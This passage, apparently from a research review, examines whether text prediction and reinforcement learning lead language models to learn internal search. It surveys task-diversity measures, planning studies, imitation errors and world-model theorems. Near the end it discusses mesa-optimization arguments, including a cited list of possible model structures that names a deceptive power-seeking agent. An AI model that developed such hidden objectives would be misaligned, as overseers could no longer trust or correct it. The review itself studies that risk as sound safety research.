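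Random text presumably scores so high because the coefficient responds to any kind of variety, including variety of vocabulary. Miranda and colleagues tested this with artificial text, varying the number of underlying concepts and the number of different words separately. The coefficient rose with the number of concepts but gradually levelled off. It also rose when they added words while keeping the number of concepts fixed. A higher value could therefore mean more tasks or just a richer vocabulary.

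The choice of unit also affects the result. Miranda and colleagues measured a mixture of five parts of The Pile, including patents, grant abstracts and web pages. The coefficient was 0.217 when every batch blended the five sources and 0.294 when each batch came from a single source. Blended batches resemble one another because each samples the same mixture. This may be why The Pile scores slightly lower than its own web pages do alone.

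The coefficient has some value as a guide to training data. Miranda and colleagues trained models on patents (coefficient 0.158), medical abstracts (0.168) or both together (0.195), with the same number of tokens in each case. The models trained on both predicted general web text best. For a model with 51 million weights, the average loss per token was 6.44 after training on patents, 6.42 on abstracts and 6.18 on the combination. But the three training sets differ in subject as well as in diversity, and two sources may cover more of what appears in general web text than one does. Lower loss could also come from better heuristics as easily as from search.

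Miranda, Yu and colleagues came closer to testing the diversity argument, mostly with image datasets, by comparing ordinary pretraining with a method that prepares a network to adapt to each new task in a few steps of gradient descent. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, ordinary pretraining did better on datasets with a low diversity coefficient and the adaptive method did better on those with a high one. This fits the diversity argument, since greater variety favoured working out a solution for each task. However, the average differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation each way. The researchers also supplied the adaptation procedure themselves, so the experiment did not test whether diversity would lead training to produce one.

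### Counting with the Vendi score

Average distance is a poor way to count kinds of text, even when the distances are right. If a collection contains *m* equally common and completely different kinds of item, the average distance between two random items is 1 − 1/*m*. Going from two kinds to four raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995. Applying this formula in reverse to the diversity coefficient would give about 1.3 kinds of text for The Pile and about 1.7 for random tokens, so the coefficient clearly isn't a count.

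Ecologists have long dealt with a similar problem. A wood with 99 oaks and one birch contains two species, but it is much less diverse than a wood with 50 of each. They therefore calculate an effective number of species, which falls when a few species dominate. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend this idea to items that don't fall into ready-made species. The user first chooses a function that gives any two items a similarity between 0, for completely unlike, and 1, for identical. For *n* items, this produces an *n* × *n* table of similarities. Dividing the table by *n* and finding its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, gives a set of numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

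exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If four items are completely unlike, all four eigenvalues are 1/4 and the score is 4. If the four items are two pairs of duplicates, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. If the members of each pair instead have a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 3.5. Unlike an average distance, the score doubles when the number of equally common, unlike kinds doubles.

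The Vendi Score also depends on how common each kind of item is, so a collection of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares scores about 1.4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces variants that give more or less weight to rare items. For the diamonds and squares, these range from 2, if both kinds count equally, down to 1.1, if only the more common kind counts. It isn't obvious which variant would suit N. The toy model of the diversity argument divides tuning evenly among instances, but a model trained on web text gets far more practice at common tasks than at rare ones. Search would be most useful for the rare tasks, where the heuristics are poor, but failing at them adds little to the training loss.

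The main difficulty is choosing the similarity function. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, used the Vendi score to count the distinct exercises in sets of 50 programming exercises written by a language model. Each set had one theme, such as cooking, and practised one concept, such as loops. They measured similarity using a second model that turns text into lists of numbers. With their best generation method, a set counted as about 13 distinct exercises, or about 12 after they removed any that were invalid, unclear or off the subject. Human experts sorted the usable exercises into about 16 groups.

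Removing the useless exercises before counting is a simple way to keep noise out of the score. But a similarity function based on an exercise's text is affected by the story as well as by the program that solves it. An exercise about adding up ingredients and one about adding up oven times may need the same loop. Exercises with nearly the same text can also need different solutions, as with the two mazes that differ by one wall. If the function compares wording, a thousand random strings would count as roughly a thousand different items, so the Vendi score would have the same problem with noise as the diversity coefficient.

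A different similarity function would solve this in principle. It would give two items a similarity of 1 when one policy serves both equally well and 0 otherwise. The toy model's 1,000 instances in 10 equal families would then score exactly 10, and any number of random strings would score 1. But computing these similarities would require already knowing the best policy for every item.

### Ratio and subspace measures

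Theorists of in-context learning avoid this difficulty by inventing the tasks themselves. In the standard setting, each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs related by

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + noise

The *d* numbers *w*₁ to *w*_d define a task and stay the same throughout a prompt. The model has to estimate them from the examples and use them to predict the output for a new input. The answers differ between tasks, but the same method, linear regression, works for every task.

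*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) measures task diversity as the ratio *k*/*d*, where *k* is the number of distinct tasks in training and *d* is how many numbers make up each task. Five hundred tasks give a ratio of 50 if each consists of 10 numbers, but only 5 if each consists of 100. Dividing by *d* makes sense because tasks with more numbers can differ in more ways, so training must include more tasks to cover those differences.

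More tasks did not always help. Letey and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer and checked it against simulations. When the test tasks varied in the same ways as the training tasks, the error fell as the ratio rose. When the test tasks varied mainly in ways the training tasks barely did, adding training tasks could increase the error. The formula's measure of mismatch between training and test tasks also predicted how well ordinary transformers did. So even in this simple setting, the number of tasks alone is not enough to predict what training will produce.

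*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "task diversity" in two senses. Some mean the number of tasks of one type, often to study how models move from memorizing tasks to solving them generally once there are enough tasks. Others mean the number of different types. Kwon and colleagues propose a definition of the second kind that accounts for overlap between types. They represent each type as a *subspace*, a set of directions in which its numbers can vary, and count the directions that the types do not share.

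Suppose that two types of task each vary in eight directions and share four of them, so together they cover 12. Kwon and colleagues found that a simplified transformer learns the shared directions slowly and then learns the other eight quickly. Training on both types was faster than training on a single type that covered all 12 directions. The trained model could also handle new tasks that combined these directions in ways not seen in training, but it failed on tasks that involved other directions.

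Both measures leave out noise, since they define a task by its numbers and not by the random errors in the outputs. The subspace measure also discounts what the tasks share. These are advantages over the diversity coefficient, but the researchers could calculate both measures only because they had written the process that generated the tasks, and nobody has a list of directions for web text.

### Varying the number of tasks

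Real tasks are also related in less orderly ways than subspaces are. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) tried to separate the number of tasks from how closely the tasks are related. They built one collection of tasks about whole numbers, such as addition, finding remainders and adding up digits, and another about permutations, which are orderings of a list. They trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks from a collection, always for the same number of steps, then tested them on tasks left out of training.

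Some of the tests used probes to look for information about the new tasks in the models' activations, and scored each probe by the share of the variation in the correct answers that it accounted for. With whole numbers, the average score rose steadily from 0.20 after training on one task to 0.37 after training on 16. With permutations, it rose from 0.21 to 0.31 at eight tasks and then slipped to 0.30. A network with random weights scored 0.215 on the permutation tasks, so training on a single task brought no improvement by this measure. Training on more tasks did leave somewhat more information about the new tasks in the transformers' activations, but a simpler type of network showed no such trend.

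How well models could use what they had learned on a new task seemed to depend more on whether they had trained on a closely related task than on the diversity of their training. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 examples of a new task, predecessor (subtracting one from a number). A model trained on eight tasks reached 72 per cent accuracy, while one trained on four scored close to zero. But the eight tasks included successor (adding one), and the four did not. When the researchers removed successor from the eight, accuracy dropped to 17 per cent. The results varied a good deal between training runs, but this drop is much larger than that variation.

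Models trained on 16 tasks, including successor, reached 21 per cent accuracy, which was lower than for models trained on eight. The total amount of training was fixed, so each task received half as much. Doubling the training raised accuracy to 36 per cent, still half of what models trained on eight tasks had achieved. Removing successor also left more training for the remaining tasks, so that comparison is also imperfect, but extra training would hardly explain such a large fall in accuracy.

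Results on the other new tasks were less encouraging. After training on eight tasks and fine-tuning on 20 examples, models scored 8 per cent on adding two numbers and taking the remainder, under 1 per cent on finding the least common multiple, and zero on sorting a list. For permutations, the apparent benefit of pretraining depended heavily on the step size used in fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, models trained on 16 permutation tasks scored 17 per cent on new ones, below the 33 per cent they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

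The experiments used very small models and did not look for search inside them, but they do show that a count of tasks alone can be a poor measure of their diversity. Successor and predecessor have different names, but a model that has learned one has learned most of what it needs for the other. Sixteen named tasks may therefore add far fewer than sixteen to N. As in the study of parallel phrases, the evidence came from training on one task and testing on another, which is a better guide to shared policies than how similar the tasks look.

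### What a measure of N would need

A suitable measure of task diversity would ignore noise, discount structure that tasks share, and count two situations separately only when their best policies differ. Because a language model is a single policy that covers every situation, the last criterion makes sense only if there is a limit on how complicated a policy can be.

One could limit each rule to a fixed length, such as 1,000 bits, and find how many rules are needed to predict a collection of text about as well as possible. Random tokens would need only one rule. If several rules could apply to the same passage, a grammar rule used in every document would count only once. The number of rules, N, would depend on the limit, so it would be a curve rather than a single number.

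A sudden drop in that curve would mark a place where one method can replace many stored answers, which is what the diversity argument requires. Suppose 10,000 printed mazes each have a solution that takes 1,000 bits to write down, and a general path-finding routine takes 2,000 bits. The mazes need 10,000 rules if the limit is 1,000 bits per rule, but only one if the limit is 2,000. For a list of unrelated facts, doubling the limit only halves the number of rules. A sudden drop would not prove that the method was search, since long multiplication also replaces many stored answers without comparing options.

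The diversity coefficient would probably rank these examples backwards. Printed mazes repeat the same few characters, so they would likely score low, while random tokens score higher than any real text.

There is no practical way to calculate such a curve for web text, because finding the shortest adequate set of rules is not feasible for a collection of any size. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as testing whether training on one passage helps with another. Those tests use an existing model, so their results depend on what that model can do. For example, a measure built on a model that cannot multiply would treat the digits of a long product as random noise and discard them.

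## How predicting text differs from controlling an environment

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, so a language model's outputs cannot change the text it has to predict. Reinforcement learning can involve *closed-loop control*, in which each action changes what the agent observes next and success depends on the outcome.

The difference is visible in the two training objectives. Minimizing the pretraining loss is the same as maximizing

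the average of Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), over texts *x* in the training data

while reinforcement learning maximizes

the average of *R*(τ), over trajectories τ that the model itself produces

A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and *R*(τ) is its total reward. To get the probability of a trajectory, we multiply together, for every step, the probability that the policy takes that action and the probability that the environment responds in that way. Changing the weights changes the policy, and therefore which trajectories occur. In pretraining, the weights affect only *p*, the probability that the model gives to text somebody has already written.

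Suppose half of all training texts begin with the token A and half with B. After A, the next token is always the same. After B, it is one of eight tokens, all equally likely. A model that predicts these proportions correctly has an average penalty of 0.69 on the first token and 1.04 on the second. Favouring A, which leads to easier text, does not help the model, because half the texts still begin with B whatever it predicts. If it gives A a probability of 0.99, its average penalty stays at 1.04 on the second token and rises to 2.31 on the first. By contrast, an agent that chose the first token itself and earned a reward for guessing the second would choose A every time and never guess wrong.

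During pretraining, the same text follows whatever the model predicts, so the model can't lower its loss by steering what comes next. A search that compared tokens by where they lead would find no difference between them. Search could still lower the loss by working out what the text will be, such as the solution to a maze printed earlier in the text.

### Preparing for text that is coming anyway

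Although a model in pretraining cannot influence later text, it can prepare for it. A transformer's *attention* mechanism lets the computation at each position read activations from earlier positions. A poor prediction of the twentieth token therefore sends gradients back into the computations at the positions before it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by imagining a separate copy of the weights, θᵢ, at each position *i*. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position *j*, training follows the gradient

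Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while those with *j* > *i* improve later predictions by changing what the model computes now. Similarly, a chess commentator who works out the likely replies in advance gives better commentary but doesn't affect the game.

Activations at one position might help at a later one for two reasons. The model may have computed something it had no use for at the time, which Wu and colleagues call *pre-caching*. Or it may have computed something for the next token that happened to be useful again later, which they call *breadcrumbs*. To tell the two apart, they trained some models without the *j* > *i* terms, so that nothing rewarded pre-caching, and measured how much worse these "myopic" models performed.

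The first experiment used an artificial task in which a small transformer reads a series of random numbers. At each position it normally has to repeat the current number, but with probability *p* it must instead multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and output the sum. A two-layer network has little room to compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each sine as the number arrives and store it.

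When *p* was 0.01, there was a 90 per cent chance that the model would never need a given sine, but ordinary training still produced a model that stored them. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes also recovered each sine from the ordinary model's activations at the position where the corresponding number appeared.

The myopic models about the size of GPT-2 were only slightly worse on ordinary text, so at that scale most of the useful traces seem to be breadcrumbs. The gap grew with scale, and Wu and colleagues no longer considered it negligible in a model with 2.8 billion weights. Today's leading models are much larger, so GPT-2 is probably a poor guide to how much they prepare.

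Preparing for later tokens can also make the next prediction worse. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a trained model will give up some accuracy on the next token if this gains more accuracy over the rest of the sequence. It predicts that a model will use most of its computation for later tokens when the current one is easy, and will work on a hard problem throughout the text leading up to it. Commenters pointed out that this trade-off depends on limited capacity, since a network with unlimited capacity could predict the next token and prepare for later ones without compromising either.

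The gradients from later tokens could therefore reinforce search, if searching ahead made those tokens easier to predict. Researchers have since found some planning inside trained language models, but how strongly training favors planning depends on what other methods would predict the same tokens.

### A shortcut that hides the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which teacher forcing makes the later tokens too easy to predict. They used star-shaped graphs like those in *The Depth Ceiling*, but their models had to write out the whole path from the centre to the goal. The prompt listed the links in random order, then gave the start and the goal.

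Suppose one arm of the star runs 6–9–17–2, another runs 6–14–3–21, and the goal is 2, so the correct answer is "6 9 17 2". A model has to trace the arm back from the goal to predict the 9. Teacher forcing then supplies the 9, so the model only has to follow the link outward from it to predict the 17.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the lookup, only the first step away from the centre still requires the trace. A trace with one mistake predicts this token no better than a guess, so the loss on it doesn't fall when the model gets only part of the trace right. If a model had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would improve its prediction.

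The researchers trained transformers, including one already pretrained on ordinary text, as well as Mamba, a network with a different design. The models learned to reproduce the answers for 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end.

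This differs from the more familiar criticism that language models' small errors compound. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer will contain at least one error about 87 per cent of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this argument concerns how a model carries out a plan when it writes, and assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor. Here training did not produce one, and the problem isn't a limit on what such models can represent, because a product of next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over whole texts.

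Writing the path backwards solved the problem, since every step from the goal toward the centre is a simple lookup. The researchers also tried *teacherless* training, which replaces the true path in the model's input with a meaningless token, so the model must predict every point from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem. A novelist may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book, but a model given both can predict the ending without learning how the author planned it. They did not test this, and later experiments make it less convincing.

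Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then trained models to predict only the first step. These models had no path to copy and so no shortcut to learn, yet every training run still failed. The shortcut therefore at most uses up training signal that could have taught the model the trace, rather than blocking learning directly. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that this was their claim. Frydenlund also found that every run succeeded when the prompt kept the links of each arm in order and put the question before the graph.

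Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got standard models to learn small versions of the task with the links fully shuffled. Several changes to the training made this possible:

- hiding random parts of the true path
- sometimes placing the goal partway along an arm
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees instead of simple arms

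Each change gives the model easier versions of the same trace, and easier versions also helped in the experiments of Saparov and colleagues. Some of the changes leave the shortcut fully available. Training on trees even taught models to solve the original stars, which training on the stars had not done.

The results were fragile. Varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed set of training graphs and the question placed after the graph. No method worked reliably on larger graphs.

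Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning at all. In one variant, models first had to match the start of every arm with its end, in sorted order, so they had no arm to choose. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The models could identify the ends of the arms but could not follow the links between them, which suggests that following links was the hard part. Xu and colleagues found that in most of the cases their small transformer solved, its attention was concentrated on the goal's arm and moved backwards along it, a route with only one way to go at each point. A model could therefore solve these graphs without comparing any options, so neither success nor failure on them is direct evidence about learned optimization.

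Other training objectives can also overcome the failure. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained models to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear. These models solved stars with five arms of length five perfectly, while models that predicted several tokens at once failed. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They were nearly perfect on five-armed stars, while ordinary models reached about 20 per cent accuracy. However, their training was unstable, and some runs produced models that only guessed.

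The task is also hard for reinforcement learning. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses star graphs as a hard exploration problem because one wrong point in the path reduces the reward to zero. Although an agent's actions have consequences, a reward that gives no credit for partial success can be as uninformative as the loss on the first step of the path.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Each star graph contains all the information needed to solve it, but records of human behaviour often omit knowledge that people acted on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this omission can mislead a model that imitates those people.

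In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but leave out what the expert knew. In these records, the opened box always contains the prize, whether it is box 1 or box 2. The model learns this pattern, which correctly predicts what happens when the expert chooses.

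Now suppose the model chooses a box itself. It picks each one half the time, as the expert did. After picking box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*: the model treats its own guess as if it were the choice of someone who knew. In the notation of causal inference,

*P*(prize | box 1) = 1, but *P*(prize | do(box 1)) = ½

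where "do" marks a choice that does not depend on where the prize is. Search would not help this model. If it compared the boxes by their predicted outcomes, both would look like a certain prize.

Feedback may not correct the error quickly either. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays machine 3. If the model counts its own choice as the expert's, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If machine 3 then fails to pay, those odds should fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, which leaves them twice as high as before the play.

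In two of three sample runs, the model settled on a machine that was not the best. When it learned from the payouts but did not count its own choices as evidence, it found the best machine in all three runs.

A similar error can occur in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, but the assistant later repeats the claim because its first statement is still in the text the model reads, where it looks like something a well-informed person wrote. The effect should be small when the rest of the text makes clear what an informed speaker would know.

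One remedy is to let the model act and then have the expert say what they would have done in the same situation. Training scores the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. A fixed collection of text cannot provide this, because it doesn't record what the expert would have done after the model departs from a record. Another record that begins with the model's choice may not show this either, because the prize may have been in the other box in that case. More text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, however diverse it is. Reinforcement learning avoids it because the model learns from the outcomes of its own choices, which can depend only on what it has observed.

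### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Some records do contain the missing knowledge, because they describe how people acquired it. A programmer's account of fixing a bug may list each test, its result and what the programmer concluded. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn from such records alone how to run new experiments.

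In their simplest environment, five variables, A to E, influence one another through links that change in every episode. An expert program first sets each variable in turn and observes what happens to the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and works out the best variable to change. The researchers trained an agent only to imitate the expert's actions, leaving out every episode in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They then tested it in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E.

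The agent earned close to the maximum reward, which required it to discover a link through its own experiments that never occurred in training, and then use it. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched the simpler rules that Lampinen and colleagues tested, such as repeating whichever change had produced the highest value. In a larger version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment on the right variables, even when it had never seen that set of five before.

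Self-delusion is not a serious problem here because the expert has no secret knowledge of the links, and its final choice depends on experimental results that the imitator also sees. It probably also helps that these results come before the choice, whereas the answer to a star graph begins with its hardest step.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that systems trained only on observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data a system receives passively need not be purely observational, because it can describe interventions made by others. Scientific papers do this, and the web contains many such descriptions.

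They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no training beyond text prediction. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of these features. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

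Text prediction can therefore produce a strategy for acting in new situations, although these environments had few variables and a narrow range of possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies. Their results don't show how the agent chose its final action. The expert it imitated planned, but the agent might have either compared the possible changes or computed the best one directly from the experimental results.

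### What a competent policy reveals about the world

An agent that can achieve many different long-term goals must have learned a good deal about its environment, whatever its method. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other, and that *P* does not change over time.

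A goal of depth *n* consists of up to *n* subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Their Theorem 1 states that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

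In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose pulling a lever turns a light red with probability 0.3. The agent must pull the lever 20 times, and its first action commits it to the goal of getting red either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The chance of at most five reds is 42 per cent, and the chance of at most six is 61 per cent. A perfect agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 5 or below and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 6 or above. The switch at *k* = 6 gives an estimate of 6/20, or 0.3, for the probability of red.

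| Goal depth (*n*) | Failure rate (δ) | True probability (*P*) | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The bound is useless for goals of depth 2 when *P* is 0.5, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. It tightens as goals get longer, so even an agent that usually fails must have learned accurate probabilities if its failure rate stays below some fixed level on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. In the last row, the permitted error is twice the true probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

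Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which an agent performed well on average.

Theorem 2 concerns agents whose goals must all be achieved immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy provides no useful bound on *P*. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and the best action may work nearly always or hardly ever. The need for a world model comes from goals that take several steps.

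*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chose its side of every bet by coin toss would achieve at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing about the environment. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

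The result for partial observation covers even an agent that observes nothing. Because the goals in the proof have no time limit, such an agent can achieve them by acting at random for long enough. It needs knowledge of the environment only for its first action, when it chooses which bet to take. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the environment's true state. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the environment. This exception matters for language models because they observe the world through text and many of their rewards depend only on text.

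None of these theorems shows that an agent searches. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every situation and goal would satisfy Theorem 1. An observer could recover the same probabilities from the table's responses, even though the table never compares two options.

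A language model in pretraining predicts one token at a time, but it differs from the short-sighted agent of Theorem 2 because it has no goals to achieve and gradients from later tokens shape its earlier computations. Its loss also depends on the probabilities themselves, not just on which option is best. If the training texts record what happened each time someone pulled the lever, the best possible prediction is a probability of 0.3 for red, which has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5. Even without goals, text prediction can therefore produce a more detailed world model than short-term goals require.

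However, that world model describes what happened when other people acted. If the people who pulled the lever could often tell when the light was about to turn red, the texts would record red more than 30 per cent of the time. The model would learn this higher figure, which would be accurate for predicting what happened to those people but too high for predicting what would happen if the model pulled the lever.

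## Whether predicting people who plan requires planning

People write most web text to achieve some goal, such as winning an argument, fixing a program or selling a house. Predicting such text is a second possible route to learned optimization. Even if the text covered only one kind of task, it might push a model toward search if the people in it were searching and the model had to predict what they would find.

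### The human-modelling argument

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often act as optimizers, so reasoning about people will probably involve reasoning about optimization. They reasoned that a system that can do so can probably reuse the same machinery to do optimization itself. To predict a person's decision, a model might even need an internal process similar to human judgement, with motives for preferring one option to another. The argument could also apply to tasks that aren't about people, as long as people produced the training data.

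Suppose a story says that Maria has locked herself out, that her brother across town keeps a spare key, and that the last bus leaves in ten minutes. A model could predict the next sentence by considering what Maria might do and which option would get her back inside. But it could also predict that she runs for the bus because it has learned from thousands of stories that characters run when someone mentions a last bus.

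In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) listed nine internal structures a capable language model could have, including a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimizes its own prediction loss, a deceptive agent seeking power, and "a loose collection of heuristics". They ruled out the heuristics, arguing that predicting agents like humans should require some degree of optimization.

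The argument is meant only for models that predict text well enough to handle other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. Even for those models, it is brief and gives no estimate of how much optimization prediction needs. "Some degree" would fit a network that searches occasionally and otherwise relies on heuristics.

### Goals, searches and objectives

A model might represent the goals of the people it predicts, run a search when it predicts someone who searched, or have an objective of its own. The human-modelling argument supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

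The argument that models must predict people who plan strongly supports the claim that models represent goals. A hungry person and a person looking for a lost ring will open different cupboards in the same kitchen, so a good predictor has to represent what each of them wants. But it can use this information without search, through heuristics such as "hungry people go to the fridge", which take a goal as input.

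A predictor needs only the result of a person's search, which weakens the case that it must search too. If many people have faced the same problem, the model can store what they usually decide. If the writer set out their reasoning first, teacher forcing puts that reasoning in the model's context, and the model can often read the conclusion from it. Search is most useful when someone has solved a new problem and the text leaves out the working. A model that searched in such cases would count as an optimizer on those inputs, but its objective would come from the text.

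The argument does not show that the model has an objective of its own. A model that used search to predict the record of a chess game would have to look for good moves for White on one turn and for Black on the next, but it would not need to prefer that either side win.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also describes pretraining as short-sighted on its face, because it doesn't directly reward optimizing for anything over the long term. The paper's concern is that people plan far ahead, so a model that predicts them well should contain machinery capable of long-term optimization, even if the model uses it only for prediction. Gradient descent might later repurpose that machinery, especially during reinforcement learning.

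A model rewarded for being helpful might at first predict what a very helpful person would write. Further training might then discard most of the simulated person and keep only the part that optimizes. Alternatively, the model might remain a predictor, now restricted to helpful text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider this second outcome plausible but uncertain, and suggest making it more likely by mixing pretraining into the later training or penalizing departures from the pretrained model.

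### Simulators and predictors

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people but don't have people's goals. In the same way, janus argues, a model trained to predict text is a *simulator*, and the characters it writes are *simulacra* whose goals it need not share. A single model can write both sides of a quarrel, and both characters last only as long as the scene.

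janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis* holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective, pursuing it with any degree of skill up to a limit set by the model's own ability. Training texts record people with conflicting goals, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not anyone's attempt to achieve something. Since a model in pretraining cannot influence the text it predicts, janus also sees no reason to expect it to prefer outcomes that make prediction easier.

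This separates a character's goals from the network's, but it doesn't explain how the network writes a character who plans. Text can develop like a simulation, one token at a time, without the network simulating anyone's thoughts. Replying to the essay, Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors that probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward in time, but still thought janus had captured the most surprising recent development in AI.

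Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, then the primes themselves. The writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Teacher forcing makes the second prime much easier to predict, since the model is given the first and can divide. A writer may also spend hours on a passage, while the model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token.

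Given these examples, whether a writer searched is a weaker guide to whether a model predicting the text will search. Training on factoring examples could reward search even where the writer did none. Conversely, hours of human planning may not fit into a forward pass, so the model would have to predict the result some other way. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way humans do.

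In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained models are. Others disputed the post's claim that this task is harder than being a human, arguing that people could also keep improving at what they do. A defender replied that the post meant only that text prediction continues to reward improvement beyond human ability.

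That narrower point is sound, but training does not always produce the abilities it rewards. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, and training can leave a high loss on a few rare digits. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the underlying mistake as a confusion of levels. A person is a predictor of the next sensation in the same sense that a language model is a next-token predictor, and these descriptions reveal little about the algorithm either one uses.

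### Predicting a chess engine's judgements

Researchers can test the argument with chess by training networks to predict the results of chess engines, which search by known methods. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that, given reasonable limits on computation, an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the judgements of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which searches through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest transformer had 270 million weights and 16 layers. To play, a simple program ran this transformer on every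 legal move and chose the move with the highest predicted value.

The researchers compared it with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, whose networks normally guide a tree search. They also tested the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on the same 10,000 puzzles.

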